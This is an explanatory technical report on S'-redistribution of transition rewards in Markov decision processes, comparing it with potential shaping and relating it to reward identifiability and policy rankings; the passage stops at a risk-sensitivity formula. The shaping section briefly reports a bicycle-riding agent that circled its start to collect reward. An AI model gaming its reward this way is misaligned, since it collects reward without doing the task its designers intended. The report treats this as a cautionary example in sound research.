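# Redistributing transition rewards across successor states in stochastic environments

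## Rewards that depend on where an action leads

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from a numerical reward. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The outcome of an action often depends partly on chance. A robot crossing ice may reach the other side or may fall, and the reward function can assign a different number to each outcome. Many such pairs of numbers have the same average. An agent that maximises its average reward has no reason to treat these pairs differently, even if one heavily penalises the fall and another rewards it.

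In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *S'-redistribution* for any change to a reward function that preserves the average reward of every action in every state. S' stands for the state the action leads to. Researchers also use "redistribution" for a different operation, which moves reward between the time steps of an episode, for instance from the end of a game back to the move that won it.

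### The Markov decision process

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability for each possible starting state, a reward function R, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. It also has transition probabilities, τ(s'|s,a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. These probabilities make up the *dynamics* of the environment. "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

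One step of the process is a *transition* (s, a, s'), which consists of the state s the agent leaves, the action a it takes and the *successor state* s' it reaches. A transition is possible if its probability under τ is above zero. Some states are terminal. An episode ends when the agent enters one, and the agent then stays there permanently and earns no further reward.

A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a when it is in state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, and the *return* of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

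G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

The discount makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away adds only about 35 per cent of its value to the return. Because the environment and perhaps the policy are random, the same policy can produce trajectories with very different returns, and most of the theory is about average returns.

The *value* of a state is the average return of a policy π that starts there:

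V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s]

The *Q-function* is the average return if the agent first takes a given action and only then follows the policy:

Q^π(s,a) = Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s')]

The sum runs over the successor states. Each contributes its immediate reward plus the discounted value of carrying on from there, in proportion to its probability. Averaging the Q-function over the actions that the policy might choose gives back the value, V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a). The difference between the two is the *advantage*:

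A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. A policy's expected return, written J(π), is the value of the starting state, averaged over the possible starting states. An optimal policy maximizes J(π). The functions for optimal behaviour are written V⋆, Q⋆ and A⋆. The optimal advantage is never positive, and it equals zero exactly for the best actions.

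### Three forms of reward

The definitions above let R depend on the whole transition. Much of the literature uses a narrower reward function, either R(s), which depends only on the current state, or R(s,a), which depends on the state and the action.

A reward of the form R(s) suits tasks in which some states are better to be in than others and it makes no difference how the agent got there, such as keeping a room at the right temperature. R(s,a) suits costs and payments that attach to the choice itself, like the fuel for a journey or the price of a lottery ticket, which the buyer pays whether or not the ticket wins. The lottery prize depends on the outcome, so R(s,a,s') is the natural form for it. The same is true of rewards for a surgical operation, or for any manoeuvre that can go wrong. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) draws much the same distinction: a state reward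 can only assign value to the states that the agent visits, a state–action reward can also distinguish between actions immediately, and a transition reward can single out one successor state for reward or penalty.

The two narrower forms are special cases of the widest one, in which the reward happens to be constant in s', or in both a and s'. There is also a way down from the widest form to R(s,a), which is to take the average over successor states:

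r(s,a) = Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s')

This is the *expected reward* of action a in state s. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that replacing R(s,a,s') with r(s,a) does not change the expected return of any policy or the optimal Q-function. They add that the dependence on s' still matters, because the two rewards are equivalent only relative to one particular τ. r is an average over the transition probabilities, so the same R yields a different r when those probabilities change.

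Papers commonly use the same letter for r(s,a,s') and r(s,a), which can hide the difference between them. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) follows this convention, and readers must tell from context which is meant. In that paper, the reward for a single transition may itself be random, and r(s,a,s') is its mean. In this report, R(s,a,s') is a fixed number for each transition, so the reward varies only with which successor state occurs. Lowercase r always means the average over successor states.

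### The ice crossing

An agent in state s stands at the edge of a frozen stretch of water and can either *cross* or *go around*. If it crosses, it reaches the far side with probability 0.8 and ends up in a ditch with probability 0.2. If it goes around, it always reaches the far side and receives a reward of 1. Both the far side and the ditch are terminal, so the episode ends after one step. Two reward functions, A and B, differ only in the rewards they assign to the outcomes of crossing.

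| Action | Successor state | Probability | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Far side | 0.8 | +10 | 0 |
| Cross | Ditch | 0.2 | −30 | +10 |
| Go around | Far side | 1 | +1 | +1 |

The expected reward of crossing is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 under A and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 under B. Nothing follows the first step, so the Q-values equal the expected rewards. They are 2 for crossing and 1 for going around, under either reward function and for any discount. An optimal agent therefore crosses, and the optimal advantages are 0 for crossing and −1 for going around. An agent that chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin has an expected return of 1.5, and the advantages under that policy are +0.5 for crossing and −0.5 for going around.

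Yet the two reward functions treat falling into the ditch in opposite ways. Someone who designed reward A regards the fall as a serious accident, worth risking only because a safe crossing is likely and highly rewarded. Under reward B, the fall is the only reason to step on the ice, because the reward for a safe crossing is zero, which is less than the reward for walking around.

Neither of the narrower forms can express reward A without changing the model. R(s,a) allows only one number for crossing, but A has two. A reward based only on the state of arrival would not work either, because crossing and going around can both end on the far side, and A gives 10 for one and 1 for the other.

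One can change the model, however. An exercise in aimacode's *17. Making Complex Decisions*, part of a collection that accompanies a standard AI textbook, asks the student to turn an MDP with rewards R(s,a,s') into a different one with rewards R(s,a), and then into one with rewards R(s), so that the optimal policies correspond. A single construction manages both. For every possible transition, insert an extra state between s and s', such as "has just fallen while crossing". The action leads first to the extra state, with the probability that the original successor state had, and earns nothing on the way. From the extra state there is only one action, which leads on to s', and the reward belongs to the extra state. Every original step now takes two steps, so the new discount has to be √γ, and the reward on the extra state has to be R(s,a,s')/√γ. The value of taking a in s is then

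√γ Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s')/√γ + √γ V(s')] = Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

which is what it was before.

For this reason, Skalse and colleagues say the choice between the three forms is usually a formality when modelling a task. They think it matters when learning a reward from data, because the data may not include the extra states. A researcher who then assumes a reward of the form R(s,a) is assuming that the true reward does not depend on the successor state, which may be false. Earlier work made the same assumption. According to Skalse and Abate, the 2000 paper in which Ng and Russell formally introduced the problem of learning a reward from data let the reward depend only on the state, and a later analysis by Cao and co-authors let it depend on the state and action.

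The three forms also differ in how closely they are tied to the dynamics. Batra keeps the reward fixed, varies the transition probabilities, and asks how much an observer could learn about those probabilities from knowing the optimal actions for every reward of a given form. With rewards R(s,a,s'), the observer can recover the transition probabilities of every action in any state that offers at least two actions. With rewards R(s,a), families of dynamics can lead to the same optimal actions, and with R(s) the observer learns even less.

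The ice crossing shows why. Suppose the agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching the far side, −4 for landing in the ditch, and 0 for going around. If the chance of a safe crossing is q, the expected reward of crossing is q − 4(1 − q) = 5q − 4, which is zero only at q = 0.8. Both actions are optimal only at that probability, so the optimal actions for this one reward function are enough to distinguish 0.8 from every other probability. No reward of the form R(s,a) could do this here, because it would be the same wherever the agent landed and the comparison would not depend on q.

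### Learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This requires a model of how the policy of the demonstrator, the person or system being observed, depends on the reward function. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Two other widely used models allow for the mistakes people make.

A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and better actions with more:

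π(a|s) = exp(βA⋆(s,a)) / Σₐ' exp(βA⋆(s,a'))

The constant β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. Skalse and Abate write the formula with Q⋆ in place of A⋆, which gives the same probabilities because V⋆(s) is the same for every action and cancels. In the ice crossing, the probability of crossing is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent, with β = 1 and above 99 per cent with β = 5.

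A *maximum causal entropy* (MCE) demonstrator does not make errors about a fixed goal so much as pursue a slightly different one. It maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ))]

where H is the Shannon entropy of the choice, a measure of randomness that is zero when the demonstrator always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight α says how much that randomness is worth. In a problem with a single decision, such as the ice crossing, the MCE policy coincides with the Boltzmann-rational one when α = 1/β, so with α = 1 this demonstrator too crosses about 73 per cent of the time, under reward A and reward B alike.

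The two models differ over several steps because the Boltzmann formula values an action as if all later choices were optimal, while an MCE demonstrator allows for randomness in its own later choices. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who may choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because the faster route goes wrong if a connection fails. This is a plausible picture of a person with limited ability to plan. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrations will seldom fit either formula exactly, and their theorems assume that the formula is right and the data unlimited.

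Even then the data may fit more than one reward function. A kind of data *identifies* the reward *up to* certain changes if two reward functions produce the same data exactly when one of those changes turns one function into the other. No amount of such data can distinguish reward functions that differ only by those changes, but enough of it will distinguish any others. In the classic example from outside reinforcement learning, a person's choices between lotteries identify their utility function up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant. The choices can show that one prize is worth more to the person than another, but they can't determine which outcomes have a utility of zero.

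## What may be changed, and by how much

Lowering the reward for a safe crossing by 10 and raising the reward for a fall by 40 turns reward A into reward B. A fall is only a quarter as likely as a safe crossing, so the two changes cancel on average. Skalse and colleagues state the general rule for given transition probabilities τ. S'-redistribution turns R₁ into R₂ if, for every state s and every action a,

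Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) R₂(s,a,s') = Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) R₁(s,a,s')

It is often easier to work with the change itself, D(s,a,s') = R₂(s,a,s') − R₁(s,a,s'). Subtracting one side from the other gives

Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) D(s,a,s') = 0

S'-redistribution therefore means adding a function D to the reward, where D's average over successor states is zero for every state and action. In the ice crossing, D is −10 for reaching the far side across the ice and +40 for landing in the ditch, so its average is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 40 = 0. Going around has only one possible outcome, so D must be zero there.

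The condition applies to each state and action separately. Raising both rewards for crossing and lowering the reward for going around is not S'-redistribution, whatever the totals come to. Within a single state and action, however, the definition sets no limit on how far any one reward may move, so long as the others make up for it. If x is the reward for a safe crossing and y the reward for a fall, every pair with

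0.8x + 0.2y = 2, or y = 10 − 4x

is a redistribution of A. Raising x to 100 is allowed if y falls to −390. With more than two possible successors there is also a choice about where the compensation comes from, since an increase for one outcome can come out of the reward for any of the others, or out of several at once. Impossible transitions have no weight in the average, so their rewards can change freely.

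### The average and the remainder

Any transition reward splits into its expected reward and whatever is left over:

R(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + N(s,a,s')

The remainder N(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') − r(s,a) is how much better or worse an outcome is than the average for that action, and it averages to zero over successor states. This split is unique. If R = u + M, where u depends only on s and a, and M averages to zero over successor states, then averaging both sides gives r = u, so M = N.

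| Action and outcome | Probability | A | Remainder of A | B | Remainder of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, far side | 0.8 | +10 | +8 | 0 | −2 |
| Cross, ditch | 0.2 | −30 | −32 | +10 | +8 |
| Go around, far side | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

A and B differ only in their remainders, which have opposite signs. S'-redistribution replaces one remainder with another without changing r, so two reward functions are redistributions of each other exactly when they have the same r.

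The permitted changes form a linear space because the sum of two functions that average to zero also averages to zero, as does any multiple of one. Someone can therefore undo a redistribution, apply two in either order, or stop partway. Adding half of D to A gives a reward of 5 for a safe crossing and −10 for a fall, which still averages 2, and adding ten times D is also permitted.

The space of redistributions depends on the transition probabilities. If the chance of a safe crossing rose to 0.9, the average of D would be 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 40 = −5. Adding D would then no longer be a redistribution, and it would make crossing less attractive.

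### Potential shaping

The best-known way to change a reward function without changing optimal behaviour is potential shaping. It comes from the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner, which can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

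Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition. Terminal states have a potential of zero. If Φ rises towards the goal, the agent earns extra reward for approaching it and pays for moving away. Over a whole trajectory the added rewards are

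[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The return of every trajectory from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, whatever the agent does.

Rewards added to individual steps can look harmful even when they are not. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that steps around a loop can carry positive shaping rewards, contrary to the common belief that a loop produces none. Suppose an agent stays forever in a state with potential −10, and γ = 0.9. It receives an extra reward of −9 + 10 = 1 at every step. The discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is −Φ(s₀), as it is for any other trajectory from that state.

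Klassen gives the 1999 proof in terms of the Q-function. The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation

Q⋆(s,a) = Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γ maxₐ' Q⋆(s',a')]

If we subtract Φ(s) from both sides of this equation, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets, we get the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, whose solution is Q⋆(s,a) − Φ(s). Shaping thus lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. An equivalent identity holds for any fixed policy, so shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies.

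Both outcomes of the ice crossing are terminal, so the only potential left to choose is the starting state's. With Φ(s) = 3, shaping subtracts 3 from every reward in the table, so A becomes +7 for a safe crossing, −33 for a fall and −2 for going around. The safe crossing still earns 40 more than the fall. No choice of Φ reduces that gap, so shaping cannot turn A into B.

When shaping adds reward at one step, it takes the reward back at other steps of the same trajectory, whereas S'-redistribution takes it from outcomes of the same step that did not happen. An agent that falls into the ditch under B therefore receives 40 more than under A, and no later reward in the episode offsets the difference. Shaping depends on the discount but not on the transition probabilities, while S'-redistribution depends on the transition probabilities but not on the discount.

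Redistribution that moves reward between time steps is closer to shaping in this respect. *RUDDER* (2018), a method for tasks with delayed rewards, preserves the total return of each sequence of states and actions, or its expected value given the sequence. In a one-step task like the ice crossing, it would have no other time step to move reward to.

Shaping also has a decomposition much like the split into r and N. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) writes every reward function as the sum of a shaping term and a "divergence-free" reward. In a divergence-free reward, the weighted total of the rewards on transitions out of each state equals the discounted, weighted total on transitions into it. Each reward function has only one divergence-free part. Of all the reward functions that shaping can produce from the original, this part has the smallest weighted sum of squares,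 so it is a convenient standard member of the group when comparing rewards.

For S'-redistribution, r is the natural choice of standard member, for a similar reason. The average square of a transition reward is

Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s')² = r(s,a)² + Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) N(s,a,s')²

because the cross term contains the average of N, which is zero. The left side is smallest when N vanishes. For crossing it is 260 under A, 20 under B, and only 4 for a reward that pays 2 whatever happens.

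### The 1999 necessity theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping is the only kind of change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, that is sure to preserve the optimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". S'-redistribution seems to contradict this. Adding D does not change the expected reward of any action, so it preserves the optimal policies for any reward function in this environment, and crossing remains optimal under reward A. Yet D is not a shaping term, because it adds 40 to the return of one trajectory from the starting state, subtracts 10 from another and leaves a third unchanged, whereas shaping would change all three by the same amount.

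The theorem's requirements resolve the conflict. Jenner and colleagues define a change F as preserving optimality if R and R + F have the same optimal policies for every reward function R *and* every set of transition probabilities under consideration. S'-redistribution meets the requirement about rewards but is defined for a single set of transition probabilities, τ.

Suppose the ice always gives way, so crossing always ends in the ditch. Under A, crossing earns −30, so the agent should go around for a reward of 1. Under B, crossing earns 10, so the agent should cross. A designer who doesn't know how strong the ice is therefore can't safely replace A with B.

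Roughly the same argument rules out other changes that are not shaping. If a change adds different amounts to two trajectories from the same state, consider dynamics in which the agent can choose between them. Under some reward function, the trajectory that receives less is ahead by less than the difference between the two amounts, so adding the change reverses the agent's choice.

Other changes can become safe if the designer knows enough about the environment. The chapter *Reward Shaping* notes that the original converse assumed complete transition dynamics, meaning that any action might lead from any state to any other. This assumes that the designer knows very little. In a grid world, for example, a designer may not know where the walls are or how often a move fails, but does know that the agent can't jump from one corner to another.

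Jenner and colleagues therefore began with a list of the transitions that might be possible and considered every τ that gives all other transitions probability zero. They proved that shaping is still the only additive change that always preserves the optimal policies, provided that the list has distinguishing actions. This means that whenever a state can lead to two different successors, the list includes one action that may lead to the first and a different action that may lead to the second. The ice crossing meets this condition, since going around can lead to the far side and crossing can lead to the ditch.

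Knowing which outcomes are possible is therefore not enough to justify adding D, even in this small example. One has to know their probabilities.

Once τ is fixed, many changes besides shaping and redistribution leave the optimal policies the same. The reward for going around could drop from 1 to −50 and crossing would still be best. This change increases the advantage of crossing over going around, which shaping and redistribution cannot do, even in combination. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given environment, including both of these operations. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this wider set but focus on shaping because it applies so broadly.

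### What the two operations have in common

A shaping term can change the reward by different amounts for different outcomes of the same action. Suppose the ditch is no longer terminal and the agent can climb out of it to a state with potential zero. Give the ditch a potential of −10 and every other state a potential of zero, with γ = 0.9. Falling in now adds −9 to the reward, and climbing out one step later adds +10, which is worth +9 at the time of the fall. Since the agent falls in with probability 0.2, the average change for crossing is 0.2 × (−9) = −1.8. Relative to that average, the shaping term adds 1.8 for the far side and −7.2 for the ditch. These differences average to zero, so S'-redistribution allows this part of the shaping term.

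But no shaping term consists entirely of such a change, except the one that changes nothing. For a shaping term to average to zero everywhere, the potential must satisfy

Φ(s) = γ Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) Φ(s')

for every state s and action a. Let m be the largest absolute value of Φ in any state, which exists because the number of states is finite, and take a state where Φ reaches it. The right-hand side is γ times an average of values that are no larger than m in absolute terms, so

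m ≤ γm

If γ is below 1, this is possible only if m = 0. Φ is then zero in every state, so the shaping term is zero too.

Without discounting (γ = 1), a nonzero change to the rewards can be both a shaping term and a redistribution. Suppose a gambler stakes one coin at a time on the toss of a fair coin and stops on reaching either zero coins or four. If the potential is the number of coins, each toss adds +1 or −1 to the reward with equal probability, so the expected reward is unchanged. However, this gives one of the terminal states a potential of 4. If all terminal states have a potential of zero and every policy eventually reaches one, the only change that is both a shaping term and a redistribution is again zero, because Φ(s) is then the average potential of the final state, which is zero.

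A change that combines shaping and redistribution can therefore be separated into the two in only one way. If there were two ways, the difference between their shaping terms would itself be a redistribution, and would have to be zero. For example, if applying both operations to A gives rewards of −3 for a safe crossing, +7 for a fall and −2 for going around, the expected rewards of crossing and going around have each fallen by 3, to −1 and −2. Redistribution can't change expected rewards, so the drop must come from shaping with Φ(s) = 3. Removing the shaping leaves changes of −10 for a safe crossing and +40 for a fall, which is D.

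### Splitting a step in two

S'-redistribution does nothing if the reward is restricted to one of the narrower forms, R(s) or R(s,a). The change D is then the same for every successor state, so it equals its average, which is zero. Skalse and Abate say that allowing the reward to depend on s' reveals structure that earlier analyses with narrower rewards did not capture. However, adding extra states turns any transition reward into one of the narrower forms without changing the task. In the enlarged process, the freedom to redistribute reward becomes a form of potential shaping.

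The extra state between s and s', called an *outcome node* (s,a,s'), splits the step into two halves, with the reward given in the second. This time the first half has no discount and the second has the whole discount γ, so the reward R(s,a,s') doesn't need rescaling.

Now give each outcome node a potential P(s,a,s') and all the ordinary states a potential of zero. The shaping terms are

first half: P(s,a,s') − 0 = P(s,a,s')

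second half: γ × 0 − P(s,a,s') = −P(s,a,s')

These cancel along every trajectory. Applied literally, then, shaping of this kind changes nothing about the total reward of a step.

The result is different if the reward for the first half may depend only on the state and the action. The shaping term there has to be replaced by its average over outcomes. If P averages to zero after each state and action, the first half adds nothing and the second half still adds −P(s,a,s'). The total reward for the step becomes

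R(s,a,s') − P(s,a,s')

which is an S'-redistribution of R with D = −P. Conversely, any redistribution D arises in this way from the potential P = −D. The averaging is essential, because it removes from the first half the amounts that would have cancelled those in the second.

To turn A into B, the node for a safe crossing needs a potential of +10 and the node for a fall needs −40. Literal shaping would add 10 to the agent's reward when it entered the safe-crossing node and subtract 10 when it moved on to the far side. For a fall, it would subtract 40 on entering the node and add 40 on leaving. Averaged over the two outcomes, the adjustments on entering are 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. The adjustments on leaving remain, and they lower the reward for the safe crossing from 10 to 0 and raise the reward for the fall from −30 to 10.

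Requiring P to average to zero only makes the correspondence one-to-one. If P has a nonzero average p(s,a), the first half adds p(s,a) and the second half subtracts P(s,a,s'), so their sum, p(s,a) − P(s,a,s'), still averages to zero. Adding the same constant to the potential of every outcome of an action therefore does not change the sum.

The ordinary states can have potentials as well. With a potential Φ on those states, the first half adds p(s,a) − Φ(s) and the second half adds γΦ(s') − P(s,a,s'), so the change over the whole step is

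[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + [p(s,a) − P(s,a,s')]

The first bracket is ordinary potential shaping and the second is S'-redistribution. In the enlarged process, both come from a single potential, with one part on the states where the agent makes decisions and the other on the nodes just after the random outcome is drawn.

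## Why no policy's expected return changes, and what does change

The ice crossing ends after one step, but most tasks last longer. Even if an agent crosses dozens of times and bases each decision on how earlier crossings went, S'-redistribution leaves its expected return unchanged. One proof uses the Q-function and covers each state and action separately. Another treats the added rewards as a series of fair bets and also covers agents with memory.

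### The proof from the Bellman equation

If we write out the value of the successor state as an average over the policy's next action, the definition of the Q-function becomes

Q^π(s,a) = Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γ Σₐ' π(a'|s') Q^π(s',a')]

Splitting the sum in two gives

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) Σₐ' π(a'|s') Q^π(s',a')

The reward function now appears only through its average, r(s,a), which S'-redistribution does not change. The policy's Q-function therefore satisfies the same equation before and after redistribution.

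The equation has only one solution. Suppose two functions satisfied it, and let m be the largest absolute difference between them for any state and action. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels r and leaves γ times an average of differences no larger than m, so m ≤ γm. Since γ is below 1, m must be zero. Q^π is therefore the same under both reward functions. V^π, A^π and J(π) are also the same, because they depend only on Q^π, the policy and the probabilities of the starting states.

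### The proof from fair bets

The change D acts like a fair side bet on every step. In the ice crossing, the agent loses 10 on a safe crossing and wins 40 on a fall, which averages to zero given the chance of falling. Because every bet averages to zero, a policy can't raise or lower its expected return by choosing which bets to take.

To make this exact, write Dₜ for D(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁), the amount that the redistribution adds at time t. The agent's return changes by

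D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

Let hₜ be the history up to and including the action at time t, that is, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to sₜ, aₜ. Given this history, only the successor state is still uncertain, so

E[Dₜ | hₜ] = Σₛ' τ(s'|sₜ,aₜ) D(sₜ,aₜ,s') = 0

Averaging over all histories gives E[Dₜ] = 0 for every t, so the expected discounted sum is also zero. This holds for the infinite sum if |Dₜ| ≤ M for every t, because the terms after the first n steps then add up to at most γⁿM/(1 − γ) in absolute value, which goes to zero as n grows.

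This argument holds however the agent picks its actions, even if it chooses at random or uses its entire history. For example, an agent that keeps crossing until its first fall and then always goes around has the same expected return under A and B, although no policy of the form π(a|s) describes it.

The argument assumes that the agent chooses its action before it knows the successor state. More precisely, it assumes that nothing the agent has observed predicts the outcome better than τ does. It therefore doesn't apply to an agent that can foresee whether the ice will hold.

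Without discounting, the invariance needs a further condition, and a finite expected episode length is sufficient. For example, suppose an agent may toss a fair coin as often as it likes, and D adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails. An agent that keeps tossing until heads lead by one will stop with probability 1, and D will then have added exactly 1 to its return. Every toss is fair, but the expected number of tosses is infinite. Discounting also prevents this gain, because a late win no longer fully makes up for earlier losses.

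Both proofs keep the agent's behaviour fixed and change only the reward, but a learning agent adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. After one crossing that ends in a fall, an agent learning from A has received −30 and an agent learning from B has received +10, so they will probably act differently next. The proofs apply to each policy the learner might try, but not to the order in which it tries them.

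### What a Q-function determines

The Bellman equation also works in reverse. Solving it for the expected reward gives

r(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − γ Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) Σₐ' π(a'|s') Q^π(s',a')

Anyone who knows the Q-function, the policy, the discount and the transition probabilities can calculate the right-hand side. Suppose the ditch is not terminal, being in it is worth −5, and γ = 0.9. If the Q-value of crossing is 2, then the expected reward for crossing must be 2 − 0.9 × 0.2 × (−5) = 2.9.

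So r and Q^π determine each other. Two reward functions have the same Q-function for a given policy exactly when they have the same r, meaning they are redistributions of each other. Skalse and colleagues prove this as the theorem that a policy's Q-function identifies the reward up to S'-redistribution. The Q-function determines the expected reward of every action, but not how that reward is spread over successor states.

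The theorem also holds for the optimal Q-function, Q⋆, because Q⋆ is the Q-function of an optimal policy. Choosing the action with the highest Q⋆ value in each state gives such a policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same for the *soft Q-function*, which plays the part of Q⋆ for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator. It satisfies

Q^soft(s,a) = Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γα log Σₐ' exp(Q^soft(s',a')/α)]

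where α is the weight on randomness. The term with the logarithm replaces the value of the successor state. It combines the average Q-value of the demonstrator's choices with the bonus for making them at random. At the edge of the ice, with α = 1 and no bonus after the episode ends, it equals log(e² + e) ≈ 2.31, of which 1.73 is average reward and 0.58 is the bonus. R again appears only inside an average over successor states, so the same rearrangement works. Anything that one can calculate from one of these Q-functions, including a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy, is the same for A and B.

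A transition reward over |S| states and |A| actions consists of |S| × |A| × |S| numbers. The Q-function imposes one condition for each state and action, so redistributions form a space of |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions, as Skalse and Abate confirm. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the reward consists of 400 numbers, and the Q-function fixes 40 averages of them, leaving 360 dimensions of freedom.

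Much of that freedom can matter little, because it concerns impossible transitions. At the edge of the ice there are two actions and three states, so there are six rewards and two conditions, which leaves four dimensions of freedom. Three of them belong to impossible transitions, such as going around and ending up in the ditch. The fourth is the trade-off between the rewards for a safe crossing and a fall.

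### The ranking of all policies

If no policy's expected return changes, the ranking of policies by expected return doesn't change either. Other changes to the reward can also preserve the ranking, and in 2023 Skalse and colleagues left open the question of which ones do. They thought the question mattered in practice because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, and then the order of the other policies matters too.

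Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of S'-redistribution, potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. Their theorem applies to policies that depend only on the current state, in a finite MDP with a discount below 1 where the agent can reach every state.

Redistribution, shaping and scaling all preserve the order of policies by expected return, J(π). Redistribution leaves J(π) unchanged, shaping subtracts the same amount from it for every policy, and scaling multiplies it by the same positive number for every policy.

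For the other direction, Skalse and Abate describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*. This is a list with one entry for each transition, which adds up the discounted probabilities of making that transition at each time step. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that transition and adding up the results gives J(π), so J is a linear function of the occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of policies that sometimes take every action fill a solid region of a flat space, without gaps. Two linear functions can rank all the points of such a region in the same order only if

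J₁ = cJ₂ + b

for some positive c and some constant b. Scaling the reward accounts for c, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state accounts for b. That leaves pairs of reward functions for which J is exactly the same.

Skalse and Abate deal with these pairs by counting dimensions. In the environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has three free probabilities in each state, and the occupancy measures span 10 × 3 + 1 = 31 dimensions. Keeping J unchanged therefore puts 31 conditions on a change to the 400 rewards and leaves 369 dimensions. Redistribution provides 360 of them. Shaping provides the other nine, because there are 10 potentials, one per state, and requiring the average potential of the starting states to be zero removes one dimension. Any change that keeps J the same is thus a redistribution, a shaping or a sum of the two.

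The ranking includes policies that choose at random, so it contains much more information than a list of the best policies. If the agent at the edge of the ice can also wait, for a reward of 0, the expected rewards are 2 for crossing, 1 for going around and 0 for waiting. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between crossing and waiting earns 1 on average, which ties with going around. Raising the reward for going around to 1.5 keeps the three actions in the same order but breaks this tie, so the ranking of policies changes. The full ranking therefore determines the relative sizes of the gaps between expected rewards, just as choices between lotteries do for a utility function.

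Skalse and Abate use this result to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Their *STARC metrics* (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) first replace each reward with a standard version that redistribution and shaping do not affect, then rescale it and measure the remaining difference. One possible standard version is

Σₛ' τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') − V^π(s) + γV^π(s')]

for any fixed policy π. This is simply the advantage A^π(s,a), used as a reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike, and that a small distance limits how much expected return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

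For an agent that chooses between crossing and going around by tossing a coin, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 under both A and B, so the distance between A and B is zero. A distance of zero is correct for an agent that maximises expected return, but badly misleading for one that cares about risk.

### Only the mean stays the same

The return of a single crossing has the same mean under A and B, but its distribution is otherwise very different. The table also includes a reward that is 2 regardless of the outcome. The table's last column gives each option's value to a particular risk-averse agent.

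| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Value to the risk-averse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, reward A (+10 or −30) | 2 | 16 | 10 | −14.6 |
| Cross, reward B (0 or +10) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Cross, 2 for either outcome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Go around | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The risk-averse agent maximises expected *exponential utility*, the average of −exp(−λG), where G is the return and λ measures its dislike of risk. This utility falls steeply as losses grow and levels off for large gains. The value of a gamble to such an agent is the certain payment it would accept in exchange:

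−(1/λ) log E[exp(−λG)]

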